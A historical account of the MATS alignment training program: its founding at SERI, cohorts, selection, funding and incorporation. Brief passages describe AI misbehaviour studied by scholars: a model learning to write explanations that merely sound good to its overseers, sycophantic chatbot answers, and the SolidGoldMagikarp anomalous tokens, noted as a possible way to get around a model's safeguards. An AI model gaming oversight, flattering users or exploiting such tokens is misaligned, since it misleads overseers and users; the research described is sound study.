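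The post contained no theorem or experiment. Kidd thought solving the problem would be enough to solve a significant part of alignment, but that it was debatable whether anyone had to solve it. For example, a training method that always produced transparent models would avoid the problem. He wanted to aim for something close to an overseer who understands everything a model might reasonably know, though he noted that nobody had formally defined this or shown it was possible.

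### How readers responded

One reader objected that people cannot name information that really does not fit into human ways of understanding the world, so an example that names it is a kind of cheating. The reader thought the first step should be to design a system that represents what people want it to represent. Kidd replied that a system limited to human concepts might lose to one that used stranger and more efficient ones, and added that he was very new to the field. The reader agreed that a system could use such concepts, as long as it also learned to describe the world in ways close to how people want to see it.

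Kidd then tried to distinguish training a finished system to explain itself from building a transparent system from the start. The reader saw no sharp line between the two strategies, since adding a part that explains the system and training further is not very different from including that part at the beginning.

A second reader suggested that a model should have to submit a written explanation for approval before training changed its behaviour, but realised while writing the comment that the model would learn to write explanations that sounded great. This was the failure Kidd had described, and the main idea of the post.

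Another scholar took on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different minds, human or artificial, will settle on the same simplified concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction. For example, you can usually predict how a gear will affect the rest of a machine from its angle of rotation, without knowing about its atoms. If AI systems simplify the world as people do, Kidd's problem of alien concepts becomes less serious.

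The scholar collected evidence on both sides, much of it from experiments, even though the program preferred theory. In one image-recognition network, a single artificial neuron responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, which no person would group as one concept. In another network, a neuron responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and also to the written word "spider", which is much closer to how people group things. The post ended with ways to test the hypothesis further.

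Wentworth commented on the post. The scholar had quoted him as about 70% confident that many AI systems would form a simple representation of human values. Wentworth replied that the figure was about the things people care about, and that he was less sure about the values themselves. He had since raised that figure to at least 85%. He also noted that the section on evidence mostly answered objections to the hypothesis and gave few reasons to believe it.

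A beginner working alone could easily have carried that misunderstanding into later research. The exercise could also save senior researchers time, since they often explain their own ideas slowly or badly. Wentworth has written that he published one of his posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because it was so hard to explain, and that he was still not very happy with the explanation. He thought the field had room for many more people who could explain other researchers' ideas. The following summer he became a MATS mentor.

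### The first cohort

According to Kidd, the pilot had five participants, who did two-month research projects after the reading stage. The organisers had planned for at least ten posts, so five is probably the number who went on to research in early 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the next cohort, with 31 scholars and 7 mentors, as the organisation's first full-scale program.

The reading stage was online, and Kidd, one of the scholars, remembers it as fairly informal. He had been living in Australia, where he completed a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland. He went to Berkeley during the pilot, before MATS had held a cohort there, and met the organisers. In early 2022 he was spending his time at the offices of Lightcone Infrastructure.

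The distillations are the clearest record of what these scholars could do. The research phase gave them two months on problems of their own, which is short for someone new to a field, and the organisers had presented it as a first step that they might extend. It helped MATS most by providing the program's next leader, Kidd. He had run an effective altruism group at his university for three or four years, and he gave the organisers recommendations based on that experience. They invited him to help with the second cohort. The role suited him because he had found research, in physics and alignment, less sociable than he wanted.

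Kidd also took over the choice of mentors. He told Into AI Safety that he had read a great deal of Hubinger and Christiano during the first cohort and that it had influenced him massively. For the second cohort, he mostly picked people whose writing had made a similar impression on him or who were around the Lightcone offices. Through Kidd, Hubinger's reading list for a dozen or so part-time scholars had some effect on what about 30 people studied the next summer. Kidd later thought that picking mentors this way was a very arbitrary way to help decide the future of AI safety, since the research directions a young field starts with can shape it for a long time.

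### The founding organisers

Kidd named Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop as the program's founding organisers. He did not say whether either was a Stanford student. People did not have to be students to work for SERI, since Kuhan Jeyapragasan had already graduated.

Zhang left to start the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and became its chief operating officer. He advertised four jobs at the center, including research engineer and chief of staff, on the EA Forum, where he posts as oliver z. Warlop stayed longer, and Kidd remembers him helping with one more program. That October, Warlop, Kidd and Christian Smith announced the third cohort in *SERI MATS Program* (2022). Smith had joined soon after Kidd and became his co-director.

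"The founders of MATS" can therefore refer to two different groups. Zhang and Warlop started the program at SERI, with Hubinger as its mentor, and Kidd was one of their scholars. MATS lists Kidd and Smith as its co-founders, which is reasonable if it means the independent organisation, because Zhang had left some time before that existed.

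## The SERI MATS cohorts of 2022 and 2023 in Berkeley

The second MATS cohort, in summer 2022, was the first that anyone could apply to. SERI published the call for applications on 27 April 2022 and later moved the deadline from 15 to 22 May. It planned to send decisions by 27 May and start training on 6 June.

### How the summer of 2022 worked

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Zhang, 2022) named six mentors: Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. MATS counts seven, so another must have joined later. Each mentor wrote selection questions meant to be enough, on their own, to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions separately. SERI wanted people who knew the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals, had already done technical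 research in a field such as physics or machine learning, and were strongly motivated to make a career in alignment.

| Stage | Dates | What scholars did | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 June to 1 July | Online reading and group discussion of one research agenda, about 10 hours a week | $6,000 for this stage and the sprint |
| Research sprint | 4 to 15 July | Two weeks of trial research with a mentor | |
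| Research | 25 July to 16 September | Eight weeks of intensive research in Berkeley | $16,000 at the end |

The sprint let mentors and scholars find out whether they worked well together before SERI paid for a summer in Berkeley. SERI also covered housing, office space and events with local alignment researchers for those who went on. The $16,000 works out to $50 an hour for a 40-hour week, as does the $6,000 if the sprint was full time. SERI's first summer fellows had earned about $19 an hour.

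Scholars from abroad could come on a B-1 visa, a US visa for business visitors. That same spring, SERI told foreign applicants to its summer fellowship that they could take part only remotely. By the next cohort, the organisers had worked out more detailed terms. A B-1 visa allowed a stay of up to 180 days but could take a long time to get. Citizens of countries in the US visa waiver program could get permission online in about three days and stay for 90 days, which was enough for the eight weeks.

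Scholars ate lunch and dinner at the offices of Lightcone Infrastructure every day. One member of Wentworth's group guessed that these meals provided at least 15% of the program's value. The same scholar went to late social events, had team meetings at ten in the morning, and slept too little for most of the first three weeks.

### The reasoning behind the design

The call included a "theory of change", an explanation of how the program would lead to better alignment research. It started from the view that alignment researchers did not yet agree on which methods would work. SERI therefore wanted to support many research agendas, so that they would not all fail for the same reason. If five agendas each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If all five depend on the same assumption, that chance could be as low as 10%. Kidd's habit of choosing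 mentors whose writing had impressed him probably made the agendas less varied, which would reduce the benefit of supporting several.

Kidd and colleagues believed that most people learn alignment research fastest by working one-to-one with an experienced researcher, and that reading alone is worse for many. They preferred that scholars spend the first few months on the mentor's agenda, where they might also help as research assistants. Later, the scholars could develop their own agendas and train others.

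This made mentors' time the scarcest resource. The organisers wrote that they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". A weak scholar takes up hours that a mentor could have given to somebody better, while a strong applicant who is rejected can apply again for the next cohort. But some will not, and the organisers would never see that loss, whereas a mentor quickly notices a weak scholar.

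They also believed that many people could become alignment researchers and lacked only contacts, colleagues, money or a willingness to take risks. Stipends provided the money, and shared housing and offices helped participants meet contacts and colleagues. SERI had provided some housing and office space during the pilot and liked the collaboration that resulted.

The strict selection did not suit people who disliked risk. One reader pointed out on the EA Forum that an ambitious undergraduate might not apply because failing the July sprint would mean losing the summer. The reader suggested that scholars rotate through two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, as students do in some doctoral programs, or that SERI guarantee other paid work, such as writing distillations. The reader thought the existing design would be fine if more than 90% of scholars got through and certain other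 conditions held. In summer 2023, 87% got through, and most of those who dropped out were working with two mentors who had told them the odds beforehand.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey answered by 72 people from the first four cohorts, or 46% of the total. Of these, 82% called their fellow scholars the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship, although mentors were the scarce resource.

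In the same survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend. By summer 2023 the stipend was $4,800 a month, down from $8,000 for the Berkeley stage a year earlier. The survey reached only people who came, so it can't show how many others would have stayed away for financial reasons.

### What changed in the next two cohorts

| | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
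| Scholars | 31 | 58 | 60 |
| Mentors | 7 | 17 | 15 |
| Online stage | 4 weeks of reading, then a 2-week sprint | 6 weeks at 10–20 hours a week | 2 weeks at 10 hours, then 2 at 40 |
| Berkeley stage | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Extension | Autumn 2022, for some | 2 months, for some | 4 months, mostly in London |

The winter cohort was almost twice the size of the summer one. Its online training was longer, and MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, among others. Applicants could also propose an agenda that wasn't any mentor's, though the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective. The Long-Term Future Fund paid the stipends.

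*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports 461 applicants for summer 2023. Mentors accepted 69 (15%) for training, and 60 continued to the research stage, ten of them remotely. One mentor found no application good enough, while another accepted 31%.

The questions, like the mentors, varied widely. For one, applicants had to spend two to four hours using language models to write questions that a chatbot would probably answer in a friendly but incorrect way, then another two to four hours testing models on them. For another, the ten-hour test that Kidd later called extreme, applicants tried to make progress on a small open problem about the inner workings of neural networks. A third was the philosophical question of whether a certain mathematical description of an ideal decision-maker captures what a powerful intelligence is.

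Even so, the organisers concluded that they had admitted some people whose future research would probably not justify mentoring them. They decided to be more selective and hired an outside firm to test the programming skills of applicants to the next cohort's experimental projects. That summer, MATS was short of money as well as mentors' time, so its leaders had to ration places among mentors, some of whom might have taken more scholars.

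The online course was less successful. It covered alignment broadly in four discussion sessions, so that scholars could follow work outside their own specialism. About a quarter of scholars attended no sessions, and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told scholars to give the course lower priority.

#### Scholar Support

In the winter of 2022–23, MATS introduced Scholar Support, a team of coaches who helped scholars choose projects, plan their work and think about careers. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week for each scholar. Mentors also helped decide who could stay on, which gave scholars a reason to hide their difficulties from them. The coaches therefore did not share what scholars told them with mentors or anyone else who evaluated scholars.

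By summer 2023 there were five coaches, and 49 of the 60 scholars saw one at least once, though ten scholars used half the hours. MATS asked the 49 how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the coaching. The average answer was $3,705, but the median was $750. One person answered $40,000 and confirmed it was not a typo. If about 30 people answered, as the figures for a neighbouring question suggest, that answer alone adds more than $1,300 to the average. The coaching was evidently worth a lot to a few people and a modest amount to most.

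The organisers then reconsidered strict confidentiality, because mentors would have benefited from knowing how their scholars were doing, and coaches from knowing what the mentors wanted. The coaches planned to help mentors manage the research as well the following winter, and to report to them with the scholars' consent.

#### The extension in London

Some scholars from summer 2022 stayed on for an extension that autumn. MATS's *Dane Sherburn* describes one of them, who shared first prize for a workshop poster with another scholar, Jessica Rumbelow. The extension after summer 2023 was larger and lasted four months. MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants. Sixteen worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that Kidd had helped to found, two stayed in Berkeley and seven worked remotely.

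MATS chose among the scholars based mainly on their mentors' recommendations, whether they had found outside funding, and a research plan that every scholar had to submit halfway through the summer. The plan had to identify a danger from AI, explain how the research would reduce it, and describe the planned work.

Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors rated their support for the research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of scholars. A reader objected that people tend to inflate such scores, so a 7 might be neutral. Mentors gave 46% of the projects a 9 or a 10, which is still a good result. One mentor commented that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about.

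#### From theory to experiments

In 2021 the organisers had chosen theory over experiments. In 2023, about a third of the final projects tested AI models for dangerous abilities or demonstrated bad behaviour in them. Another fifth were in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers. A reader worried that MATS was favouring projects with quick, visible results over more speculative ones.

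The organisers replied that MATS was by then mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on AI systems built with methods like today's. They thought research that was often tested against reality usually had the highest expected benefit, and supported speculative work mainly in case the field needed a new paradigm. They acknowledged that their funders' preferences had some influence on which mentors they chose. They had turned down only about two people who offered to be mentors, so choosing differently from the same list could not have made the program very different.

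#### Worries about growth

Some critics thought programs like MATS were expanding the field too fast. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, responded to concerns that there would be too few jobs, that some scholars would end up making AI more powerful, and that newcomers would simply adopt their mentors' opinions. Kidd expected new organisations, some of them started by former scholars, to provide jobs. He argued that most scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, because the typical scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS put scholars with different mentors in the same housing and discussion groups to discourage deference to mentors.

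Kidd also estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical AI capabilities researchers. He based this on his view that most capabilities research is fairly pointless and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. The summer 2023 survey offers a little direct evidence that MATS drew people away from capabilities work. In it, 41% of scholars said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company, and one wrote that the alternative was a supporting role in capabilities research.

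### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

A well-known result from these cohorts began as a side effect of another project. In early 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, described strings of text that made OpenAI's language models behave very strangely. MATS lists the work under the summer 2022 cohort, but Rumbelow and Watkins did it the following winter.

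A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use the same fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position in a space with that many dimensions. Tokens with related meanings tend to be close together.

Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to find a prompt that would produce a chosen output. Their method adjusts the embeddings of a trial prompt, step by step, to make that output more likely. Most positions in embedding space do not belong to any token, so the search has to stay close to the ones that do.

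To see how the tokens were arranged, they used k-means, a standard method that sorts points into groups and finds the centre of each. They then looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting it to be typical of its group. Instead the same few odd strings kept appearing, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens lay near the average position of the whole vocabulary, not near the zero point of the space as they had first guessed.

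A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". It turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182".

Rumbelow and Watkins could not control ChatGPT's settings, so they moved to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the same prompt should always have gotten the same answer. They tried 12 wordings of a request to repeat a string. The answers included claims that the model could not hear, spellings of unrelated words, and insults. In reply to one token, it sometimes wrote "You are a banana." Some answers changed between attempts despite the zero temperature. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model gave several answers almost equal probability, so tiny rounding errors could change which one it produced.

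They then searched the whole vocabulary:

1. They asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and discarded those it repeated correctly, which left a few thousand.
2. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and compared its copies with the originals, which left 374.
3. They sorted these into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones were often fragments of common words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

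The boundary between the two groups was partly a matter of judgement. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, measured the effect more carefully in three models with accessible embeddings. Each prompt contained three examples of a string followed by its exact copy, then a new string to copy.

| Model | Odd tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
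| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every one of the nonsense strings, so the odd tokens did not fail simply because they looked strange. GPT2-xl did best on the odd tokens, and it was also the model in which they tended to lie farthest from the average position rather than closest to it. That fits the idea that being near the average makes a token hard to repeat, but three models are too few to establish it.

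Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the models. The vocabulary came from text scraped from the web, but OpenAI selected the training text more carefully. A string could therefore be common enough in the first collection to get its own token, yet too rare in the second for the model to learn what to do with it. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp* supplied good evidence for this when they found several of the strings in a list of usernames from r/counting, a Reddit community devoted to counting. Its most active members had presumably posted often enough for their usernames to become tokens.

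By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT had stopped responding in this way, apparently because OpenAI had fixed the problem. Other companies' models had the same problem. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, gave the same explanation and developed ways to find such tokens automatically in many models. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, drew attention to similar tokens in two Chinese models. A stray token of this kind in a document can break a program that relies on a model, and an attacker might use one to get around the model's safeguards.

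The post was popular on LessWrong but less influential among academics. It has 683 points on the site's *MATS Program* list, about twice as many as any other post near the top, but MATS counts only 18 citations. A paper on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear, came partly from the winter cohort and has 757 citations.

### The open letter and the reply

Before the summer 2023 cohort began, *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) called for more teaching on how to do research. Its writer, a software engineer, argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, which studies how evidence supports theories and what makes a method sound, because the field had no paradigm, the concept of risk was poorly understood, and the work involved ethics as well as science. Researchers in AI companies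 could correct some mistakes by running experiments, but independent researchers usually could not afford to, and the writer thought too many of them based their arguments on intuition.

MATS scholars had a few months to pick up the good habits that doctoral students learn from their supervisors over several years. The writer had looked through the previous cohort's seminars and found almost nothing on method except a session on technical writing and a debate about how much to invest in interpretability. In the letter, the writer asked for more seminars on the philosophy of science, research strategy and ethics.

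The letter also included more contentious claims. The writer thought that future alignment theorists should spend less time on machine learning courses and more on cognitive science. The writer also argued that leading AI companies would probably ignore even a brilliant idea from an outsider, because they planned to have AI systems do alignment research. For similar reasons, the writer saw little point in people studying neural networks by hand, except to test particular scientific theories.

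Readers mostly criticized these claims. One replied that engineering teaches people to think concretely, and that running experiments quickly makes it harder to stay wrong. The same reader thought it ridiculous that companies would refuse a real solution to alignment. Another said that scholars often worked on small interpretability problems for practice, as students do in older sciences. Someone who worked from the MATS office had just spent a weekend trying to get ChatGPT to interpret individual neurons. ChatGPT found meaningful patterns for one or two out of 50, which suggested that automation would need better theory first.

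There was also some doubt about whether the organisers were the right people to address. One reader thought they left questions of research philosophy to the mentors. That was partly true, since mentors had the final say on projects and their own training, but MATS also ran an optional general curriculum for scholars.

One of MATS's directors replied that the program already trained scholars in breadth, depth and originality. Breadth meant reviewing the literature, collecting useful ideas from different fields and noticing gaps. Depth meant forming testable hypotheses, carrying out the research and checking at set points whether it was still worth continuing. Originality meant identifying a specific danger and working backwards to a problem one could start on now. The winter cohort had included several workshops on research strategy, and Scholar Support offered individual help with it. The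 organisers planned more workshops for the summer but did not think ethics seminars would be useful to most scholars.

The letter-writer was pleased, and said MATS already seemed to be doing most of what the letter proposed, though outsiders could not see it. The writer and the director still disagreed about originality. The writer thought five to seven approaches to alignment were probably enough, and that researchers should develop the existing ones. The director saw some chance that the field would need a completely new approach, and preferred to back a wide range of approaches.

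Kidd called the third skill epistemology in May 2023, but by December the MATS organisers were calling it taste, or good judgement about what to study and when to stop. Mentors rated the summer 2023 scholars 7.1 out of 10 for taste on average, about the same as for technical depth (7.0) and a little higher than for breadth (6.7). The scholars' research plans received an average grade of 74 out of 100, and tended to lose the most marks in the sections on which danger the research addressed and how it would help. This suggests that scholars were better at planning a project than at explaining why it would make AI safer, which gives some support to the letter-writer's main concern. Some scholars had neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not want an extension, so the grades may understate their ability.

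More seminars would probably not have fixed this. MATS held 23 that summer, and attendance was so low that Rocket and colleagues planned only 12 to 16 for the next cohort.

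## How MATS separated from SERI, 2021 to 2024

Open Philanthropy stopped describing MATS as a SERI program between June and November 2023. It named SERI in its description of every known grant for MATS up to June 2023, and in none from November 2023 onwards. Neither SERI nor MATS seems to have announced the separation. MATS Research, the charity that now runs the program, also dates from 2023 and received its first money in January 2024.

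Stanford's part in the change was limited. Open Philanthropy gave none of its MATS grants to the university, even in 2021, and by 2023 BERI employed the two people running the program.

### Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS

| Date | Amount | Paid to | For | SERI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | First cohort | Yes |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second cohort | Yes |
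| October 2022 | $457,380 | Conjecture | London extension of the second cohort | Yes |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third cohort | Yes |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | Yes |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | Conjecture | London extension of the third cohort | Yes |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | BERI | Fourth cohort | Yes |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | Yes |
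| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | BERI | MATS, no cohort given | No |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | AI Safety Support | Winter 2023–24 cohort | No |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | AI Safety Support | Sixth and seventh cohorts | No |
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | MATS Research | Sixth and seventh cohorts | No |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | AI Safety Support | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars | No |

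Some of these amounts combine two or three smaller grants. They total about $17 million, including $7,160,557 from the period when Open Philanthropy still named SERI.

That $7.2 million is about four times the $1.75 million that Open Philanthropy gave SERI for its work at Stanford, or three times SERI's total if that includes the summer fellowships that Open Philanthropy funded through BERI. SERI also had other donors. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists $333,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. MATS received more than twice as much as SERI did from all its known donors. MATS's total funding passed SERI's in November 2022, a year after MATS received its first grant.

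Open Philanthropy wrote that the first MATS grant followed its May 2021 support, apparently the stipends for SERI's summer fellows. BERI had also handled those stipends, so the organisers could use an existing arrangement.

BERI and AI Safety Support together received almost $3.6 million in grants for the third cohort, in the winter of 2022–23, but less than $1.7 million for the fourth, which had two more scholars. MATS put the cost of a scholar at about $35,000, not counting staff time, on its fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. At that price, 60 scholars would cost about $2.1 million. MATS may have had money left over from the winter, but the smaller grants help explain why its leaders had to ration places that summer.

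#### Entries that may describe the same money

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures often list the same grant. For example, the $2,047,268 grant for the third cohort appears in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* and on Open Philanthropy's site. The two entries for June 2023, however, are separate grants. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* mentions the grant to AI Safety Support as additional money for the same cohort. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* gives the date of that second grant.

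The figure for the second cohort may include money added later, because Open Philanthropy updated it in January 2023, months after the cohort had finished.

The largest risk of double counting is in 2024. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $3,000,000 from Open Philanthropy on 11 June and $382,029 on 15 November, which together equal the grant for the sixth and seventh cohorts. It also lists $1.5 million from BERI, which had received $2.6 million for MATS in November 2023 and held $5.4 million in donor-restricted funds at the end of that year. The $1.5 million was therefore probably the unspent part of earlier MATS grants, so adding it to the table would count it twice.

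MATS also lists $660,000 in funding dated 30 December 2024, apparently from Open Philanthropy too. It matches none of the grants in the table, and including it would bring the total to about $17.7 million.

#### Other donors

Other donors gave far less. The Long-Term Future Fund paid the third cohort's stipends. Donors on Manifund paid about $190,000 for another 8.5 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, at a final cost of $22,400 each. In 2024 Founders Pledge, the charity that had recommended SERI to its donors three years earlier, gave MATS Research $584,000, and the Foresight Institute gave it $70,000. Kidd wrote on Manifund that having a variety of funders let MATS run larger programs with more diverse research.

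### The organisations that held the money

Neither SERI nor MATS was a legal entity. A program like that cannot easily receive a charitable grant or sign a lease in its own name, so it often finds a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that does these things on its behalf. The sponsor is legally responsible for how the program spends the money. MATS states that BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024.

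#### BERI

BERI, a charity whose stated strategy was to help university groups, provided most of its clients with small services that universities find hard to arrange. MATS was a much larger undertaking. According to its tax return for 2023, BERI spent $3,722,621 on MATS that year, 60% of its program spending. It spent a total of $2.5 million on its work with research groups at UC Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Stanford and other universities.

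Only about $540,000 of the MATS money went out as grants. BERI spent the rest directly on things like staff, travel and space. It employed Kidd and Smith full time as "co-director, MATS program". Kidd received $155,465 in pay and benefits and Smith received $143,237, each slightly more than BERI's executive director, Sawyer Bernath ($141,933).

The growth of MATS is also visible in BERI's accounts as a whole:

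| BERI, all programs | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $3.4 million | $7.0 million |
| Travel | $324,000 | $1,574,000 |
| Rent and other costs of premises | $109,000 | $434,000 |
| Employees | 17 | 30 |

MATS probably accounts for most of the increase, since it brought scholars to Berkeley twice a year and gave them housing and desks. BERI's 2022 return, which Intellispect reproduces, has no separate entry for MATS. It lists Stanford among the universities whose research groups BERI helped, and MATS was presumably part of that collaboration. The 2023 return lists MATS as a separate program and describes it without mentioning SERI. But BERI filed that return in November 2024, so the description may reflect MATS as it was then, not as it was in 2023.

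#### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support is an Australian charity that Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn founded in 2020 to help people who are starting out in AI safety or moving into it. Like BERI, it acts as a fiscal sponsor for projects without a legal entity of their own.

CivicGraph (2026), a site that compiles charity records, gives the organisation's income for the 2023 financial year as $5.7 million, presumably in Australian dollars. The organisation paid out $4.7 million in grants that year, nearly all of it abroad, and ended the year with net assets of only $27,000. A year earlier, its liabilities had slightly exceeded its assets.

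Much of that money probably went to MATS scholars as stipends. In summer 2023 the stipend was $4,800 a month, so three months for 60 scholars would have cost up to $864,000. The $1.24 million that AI Safety Support received for the cohort would have covered this, but BERI's new grant of $429,000 would not. MATS Research later reported paying no grants to individuals in 2024, when AI Safety Support received another $3.1 million for the program. Stipends can't explain all of the money, though, because AI Safety Support also received $1.5 million for the third cohort, whose stipends the Long-Term Future Fund was paying.

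#### Conjecture

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, provided the space for the extensions there. The October 2022 grant paid for an office and operations support for scholars who had started in Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*. A second grant covered the same costs for the next cohort, as Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* describes. The next extension was based mainly at the London Initiative for Safe AI, which Smith had co-founded with Kidd.

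#### A donor's view of the arrangement

This arrangement could confuse outsiders. Before the summer 2024 cohort, a donor on Manifund asked whether MATS was a registered charity, because he wanted to give from a donor-advised fund, an account that can usually pay only registered charities. Austin Chen, who replied for Manifund, was not sure, but offered to accept the money and forward it. The donor had meanwhile worked out that he could send it to BERI and mention MATS, which Chen had not known was possible.

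### Whether Stanford ever employed MATS staff

There is no sign that Stanford held any of MATS's money. All of Open Philanthropy's known grants for MATS went to BERI, AI Safety Support, Conjecture or MATS Research. Stanford did hold money for SERI, including the first grant of $250,000, so Open Philanthropy was able to pay the university but chose to fund MATS through other organizations.

It is less clear whether Stanford paid any of the staff. In spring 2022 Kuhan Jeyapragasan was still SERI's only full-time employee, so SERI had nobody working full time on MATS just before the second cohort started. The founding organisers, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, may have worked part time or without pay, or BERI may have paid them. Jeyapragasan or SERI's student organisers may also have helped with the 2021 trial during hours Stanford paid for. If so, Stanford's contribution was small and lasted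 only a few months.

SERI still mattered in the early days because its organisers had the idea for MATS, recruited the first scholars and already had a relationship with both Open Philanthropy and BERI. Unknown students without two years of SERI programs behind them would probably have found it harder to get $195,000 to train alignment theorists.

### Kidd and Smith

Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith ran MATS throughout the separation, and their links to Stanford were fairly weak. Kidd had studied in Australia. His MATS biography lists "independent research in AI alignment" for SERI, which refers to his time as a scholar in the first cohort.

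Smith studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and did research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He then worked in operations for several organisations and ran educational programs, including the Uncommon Sense Seminar. This was useful experience for MATS, which had to house, feed and teach dozens of people, and he is now its chief operating officer. His biography includes no role at SERI before MATS.

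By the end of 2022, Zhang had left and Kidd and Smith were in charge. They worked in Berkeley, and BERI paid their salaries for the following year. Almost their only remaining connection to Stanford was SERI's name.

### How SERI dropped out of the name

MATS was at first plainly connected to SERI. In *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021), Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop wrote that SERI had been running the trial. Kidd and colleagues announced the second cohort in April 2022 as the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program", and that October the program was called "SERI MATS".

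Kidd wrote about "MATS" without the "SERI" prefix in May 2023, though he may just have been shortening the name. In June, Open Philanthropy still called the fourth cohort part of "SERI's" program. The change appears in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, which names AI Safety Support as BERI's partner. Good Ventures' description of the other grant from that month names BERI as AI Safety Support's partner. Open Philanthropy had previously described both charities as working with SERI.

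The program's name also changed in these descriptions, from "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" to "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which made theory one subject among others. Its stated scope grew from alignment alone in the June description to "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". The new wording described the scholars' work more accurately, since most of them no longer worked on theory.

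Open Philanthropy's descriptions give no reason for leaving SERI out, and MATS and SERI do not appear to have published one. There is no public evidence of a quarrel. The most likely explanation is that the name no longer reflected SERI's role, because SERI did not pay for the program, employ its directors or host its scholars. Confusion may have been another reason. Earlier in 2023 the Existential Risk Alliance had given up the name CERI partly because so many groups had similar names, and "a SERI program run by BERI" must have often needed explaining. The change cost MATS its association with Stanford, whose name had helped SERI attract speakers and donors, but by late 2023 MATS had mentors from leading AI companies and four completed cohorts to show applicants.

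### MATS Research becomes a charity

MATS Research was formed in California in 2023, according to its 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces. The return gives only the year. For 2023, MATS filed a 990-N, a short electronic notice for charities that normally take in no more than $50,000 a year. The 2024 return shows no assets at the start of the year. The organisation therefore existed on paper for part of 2023 while BERI still ran the program's finances.

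It is unclear whether MATS incorporated before or after it dropped SERI from its name. The name change may have made incorporating more urgent, because BERI mainly worked with university groups and MATS no longer claimed to belong to one.

BERI first sent money to MATS Research on 29 January 2024. That transfer was for $1,000, presumably as a test. BERI sent $499,000 four days later, $500,000 in May and another $500,000 in June. Kidd and Smith probably moved from BERI to MATS Research around the time of the first transfers. MATS Research paid Kidd $123,879 and Smith $112,551 in 2024, about 82% of what BERI had paid each of them the year before. If their salaries stayed the same, that is roughly ten months' pay, and they would have moved at the end of February or the beginning of March.

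They became co-executive directors under a board of three unpaid members: Joshua Jacobson as president, Michael Aird as secretary and Abigail Olvera as treasurer. Neither Luby nor Edwards, the professors who led SERI, was on the board.

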